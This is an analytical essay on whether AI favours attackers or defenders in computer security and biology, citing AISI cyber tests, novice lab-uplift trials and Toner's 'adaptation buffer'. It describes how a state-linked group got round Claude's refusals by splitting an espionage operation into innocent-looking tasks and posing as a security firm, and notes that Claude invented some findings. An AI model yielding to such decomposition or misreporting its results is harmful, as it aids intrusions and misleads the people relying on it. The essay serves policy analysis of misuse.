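Better AI has the same effect as more effort, so the formula, like the example of the company and the thief, implies that Andreessen's principle may fail for one generation of AI and hold for a later one.

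In the last column, defenders have the computing power to search twice as hard, which is the advantage Zuckerberg expects large institutions to have over small groups. This halves the number of zero days at every stage, but attackers still do best when defenders have found about half the flaws.

Because the model treats the two searches as independent, the attacker and the defenders find the same flaw only by chance. In practice, two people who use the same AI will probably find the same flaws more often than that, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defenders. Andreessen could have used this argument, since it gives defenders a reason to want the same AI as the attackers. But the model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Programmers add them all the time, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

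The model also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, although someone still has to write and install a repair. If defenders repair only a share *r* of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them, the attacker's expected total becomes *A* × (1 − *rD*/*N*). If both sides find all ten flaws, the attacker has one left to use when defenders repair 90% of them in time, and five when they repair half. When *r* is half or less, every improvement in the shared AI helps the attacker, and the later stage that favours defenders never arrives. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related objection that the theory helps only companies that invest in defence.

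Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers one point of attack must be almost certain to hold it, and with enough investment the defender must be able to cover every point. At lower levels of investment, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit, and success at any one gap must give the attacker some benefit.

Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet these conditions. If each defensive missile has a 90% chance of destroying its target, and ten attacking missiles face ten defensive ones, about one gets through. If a hundred face a hundred, about ten get through. The ship can't fire enough missiles to form a solid screen, because they would interfere with each other. Growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker, however large the two forces become.

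Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, but these seem more like missile attacks than attacks on software. A vaccine against one virus may not work against another, so defenders can't protect people just by preparing for ten possible viruses. Respirators, air filters and ultraviolet light work against many germs at once, which is a good reason for Buterin and Amodei to favour them. But giving everyone an AI assistant doesn't supply this equipment, which has to come from factories and builders.

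Defenders may fail to stop an attack even if they have better AI than the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a very capable AI for predicting proteins might fail to find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker AI designed. A lead can also disappear as a field nears the point where better AI no longer improves the result. Both possibilities weaken LeCun's claim that smarter good AIs will take down bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, though a single study isn't conclusive.

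*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that deciding which side the balance favours is useful, because the term can refer to how often people attack, how much damage they do or how difficult attacks are, and because people should try to shift the balance towards defence whatever the answer. This is close to Buterin's view but less helpful to Andreessen and LeCun, who argue for releasing AI freely based on a prediction about who will win.

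### When publishing helps defenders more

Zuckerberg compares open models with open source software, which he thinks is more secure because many people can inspect it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined this kind of comparison after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator. Critics of the delay had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

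Publication helps an attacker most if he is skilled enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it himself. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". A government with excellent researchers may be above it, and someone who can't understand the paper is below it. What a developer publishes affects who is in the zone. A paper is useful to people who could build the model themselves, while the model's weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train one.

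Andreessen and Zuckerberg both argue that China will get American models anyway, but their argument concerns an attacker at the top of the zone or above it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, because many others have less talent and fewer computers.

They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher used it, everyone would publish. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Meta would face this question if it justified releasing a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one already available.

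Publishing a danger helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, a good remedy exists, and they can apply it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually repair a flaw within weeks, and millions of computers then install the repair automatically.

In other fields, the same knowledge helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher explained how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the shape of its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Research on making a virus may do little for defenders if nobody can make a vaccine against it, as with HIV. If two hostile countries had both learned to enrich uranium in the 1960s, each could have destroyed the other's cities, but that knowledge wouldn't have helped them build better shelters.

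Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI often resembles these cases because it exploits habits that people can't easily change. In one early example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

Detection can help, and a model that writes fake news may be good at recognising it. But when the team that built one such model, Grover, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. A swindler could do the same with any detector he can download. Detecting fake voices might also require someone to monitor ordinary telephone calls.

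Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This weakens Zuckerberg's comparison with open source software. It weakens LeCun's case for openness less, because they leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as medical advice in local languages in Senegal. They were also thinking of the models of 2019. Today's models are far better at helping people with little skill, which widens the Goldilocks zone, but they are also far more useful to defenders.

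### What one success costs

Good defences don't prevent every attack, so the number of people who try also matters. A simple formula combines the two:

expected successes = users × share who are malicious × attempts each × share of attempts not stopped

Suppose a billion people have a personal AI and one in a million of them is malicious. Each malicious user makes one attempt, and defences of every kind, including the attackers' own incompetence, stop 99.9% of attempts. The expected number of successes is

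1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 1 × 0.001 = 1

If the crime is card fraud, banks can tolerate far more than one success. Suppose that one in a thousand of the billion users is a fraudster who makes a hundred attempts, and that banks stop 99% of those attempts. A million frauds succeed. At $200 each, they cost $200 million, or 20 cents per user, which banks can recover through fees. If the crime is starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, the single success in the first example is a catastrophe, and nobody can compensate the victims.

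If the attempts are independent, an expected number of one successful attack means about a 63% chance of at least one. To reduce that chance to about 1%, defences would have to stop 99.999% of attempts. If the chance were 1% each year, the chance over 30 years would still be about 26%.

LeCun's belief that most people are good concerns the share of users who are malicious, and the first example already assumes that only one person in a million is. The figure for attempts is probably too low, because someone refused by one assistant can try another. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, whose members had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They used AI for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices.

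The formula also treats attempts as independent, but attackers share what they learn. If one finds a way round a popular model's safeguards and posts it online, all attackers' success rates could rise the same day. A defence that has stopped 99.9% of attempts for years may not keep doing so.

### Computer security

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In one test, "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

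In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight Chinese models with closed ones on this and other tests. GLM-5.2 got about as far through the network as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

The best hosted models are well ahead of these. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also measures how long a human expert would take to do the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated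 this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that newer models have since exceeded that trend. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

These results undermine LeCun's claim at the United Nations that people greatly overstate the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. A model that can carry out many steps of an attack by itself gives a malicious user more help than a search engine could. However, the simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the tests measure *A* in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula but not *D*. They show a good deal about what might happen to a neglected network but little about what might happen to one whose defenders also use AI.

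The prices matter for Zuckerberg's argument about computing power. AISI estimated that a single long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek's weaker model. Large institutions can still afford many more, but a small group no longer has to ration its attempts. Refusals by the open models hardly interfered with the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

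In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic said that Claude had done most of the work and people had stepped in only for a handful of decisions. The attackers got round Claude's refusals by dividing the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

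The case is evidence against relying on an assistant's refusals alone. It also shows the advantage of a hosted model, since Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It couldn't have done any of this if the spies had run an open-weight model on their own computers. But the warning came too late for the organisations the spies had already broken into. Claude had also invented some of its findings, such as passwords that didn't work, which slowed the spies down. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes.

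We can't tell from the GTG-1002 case whether defenders with equal AI would have kept the attackers out. Anthropic was describing its own product and published few details that outsiders could check. The developer of a hosted model also sees only the attacks that pass through that model, so nobody knows how many similar attacks used something else.

Of the fields considered here, computer security is still the one where Andreessen's principle is most likely to hold. Defenders can search their own software for flaws before they release it, copy one repair to millions of machines, and try again after most failures. Whether they benefit from AI depends heavily on how quickly they install those repairs.

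### Biology

LeCun and Amodei disagree about whether an AI can supply the practical skill that biological work requires. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers tried to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

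Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Nobody taught the volunteers how to do the work or use the equipment. They had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On these figures alone, the AI appears not to have helped, which would support LeCun.

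With only nine successes, though, the result is very uncertain. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of success.

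The trial therefore doesn't refute Amodei's statement that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling" the likelihood of success, though it doesn't support tripling. Amodei was describing different measurements, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The volunteers' partial progress was more favourable to AI. About 69% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 55% of those without, and those with AI did so six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more volunteers reached the stage with AI than without it. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

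Novices did much better with AI when the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four question sets that experts also answered, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

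The two studies suggest that in mid-2025 a beginner could get good answers from an AI without being able to use them to make a virus. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anyone who had judged the danger by that score would have expected the volunteers to do much better.

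Their failure has two possible explanations, with different implications for later models. LeCun's is that the work takes skill people learn by watching and practising. Volunteers in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than anything else, including any single AI model. If this is the main reason, improving the written advice may not change much, though an AI that watches through a camera might.

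The other explanation is that the advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the volunteers' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave better answers, so the trial is less reassuring about today's AI. But correct advice may still not be enough, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

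In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half the volunteers without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected beginners to find difficult.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they also had to stop after eight weeks and couldn't study at home, which made the trial harder in other ways. All the volunteers were beginners, so the trial can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

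The two trials measured how much AI helps a potential attacker, but not how much the same AI would help defenders, such as a public health agency trying to detect an outbreak or a company developing a vaccine.

Research on open models provides the best evidence against depending on any single defence. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found several open-weight models comparable to the frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack. Her team recommends four defences: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials such as synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and responding fast enough to deter attackers.

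Suppose each of the first three of these defenses independently stops 90% of attempts. By the earlier formula, they stop 99.9% together, so one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If an equally capable open model makes the limits on information useless, the other two stop 99%, and ten in a thousand succeed. Guerra's point that information is a small step is therefore reassuring only if someone is guarding the later steps.

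### How long a defensive lead lasts

If equal AI isn't enough, defenders need better AI than attackers have, or time to prepare before attackers get the same AI. Hosted models have usually been ahead of open ones, and that gap limits how long a defensive lead can last. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at about four months in May 2026.

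In July, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at cybersecurity as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The current gap may be slightly shorter than measured, because AISI's testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. The testers don't know whether open models will match the large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026, but if the lag stayed the same, they would do so between August and November.

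If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months newer can complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Under the older estimates, a doubling time of eight months and a gap of six to ten months, the ratio was about 1.7 to 2.4. If these estimates are right, the defenders' lead in ability has hardly changed, but they have less time before attackers reach the same level.

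Defences differ in whether they depend on a more capable AI or on enough time. An AI that filters fraudulent emails may only need to stay more capable than the swindlers' AI, but replacing a hospital's computers or building a vaccine factory takes time, however large the defenders' lead in ability.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. She thinks it is a mistake to try to permanently stop dangerous abilities from spreading. The best model at any time may need a huge data centre, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Within a couple of years, an equally capable model may run on a laptop with a good graphics chip.

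Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. At first governments could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The comparison somewhat supports Andreessen's warning about totalitarian controls, if the aim is to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading. It doesn't support his conclusion that developers should publish at once, since Toner wants them to keep new models private for a while.

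Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous model, or by testing for dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Earlier testing can make the buffer longer than the four to seven months between a hosted model and its open equivalent. For computer security, Toner suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure and putting the newest AI into widely used defensive software. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many viruses.

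Only some of the measures on this list involve what LeCun describes as good AI fighting bad AI. A stockpile of masks, for example, works even if the attacker's AI is smarter than the government's. Toner's strategy is therefore less vulnerable than LeCun's if attack turns out to be easier than defence, but much of it is slow and expensive, and the work has to start before an attack.

In the months before an open model catches up with a new one, the maker of a popular browser may have time to use the new model to find flaws, repair them and send the repairs to its users. That would not be enough time to replace all the outdated equipment in a country's hospitals or power stations. Defenders benefit only if they can use the new model during those months.

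The timing is worse in biology, where some defences take years to build. A lead of four to seven months might be enough to tighten the rules on DNA orders, but not to develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner admits that her strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly, if several dangers arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make already public models much more dangerous. The last of these would end the buffer even if no new model were released.

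She thought in 2025 that the buffer for AI that helps beginners make known viruses had already begun. Governments have since started to use it. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported in November 2026. By then Anthropic had judged that one of its models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.
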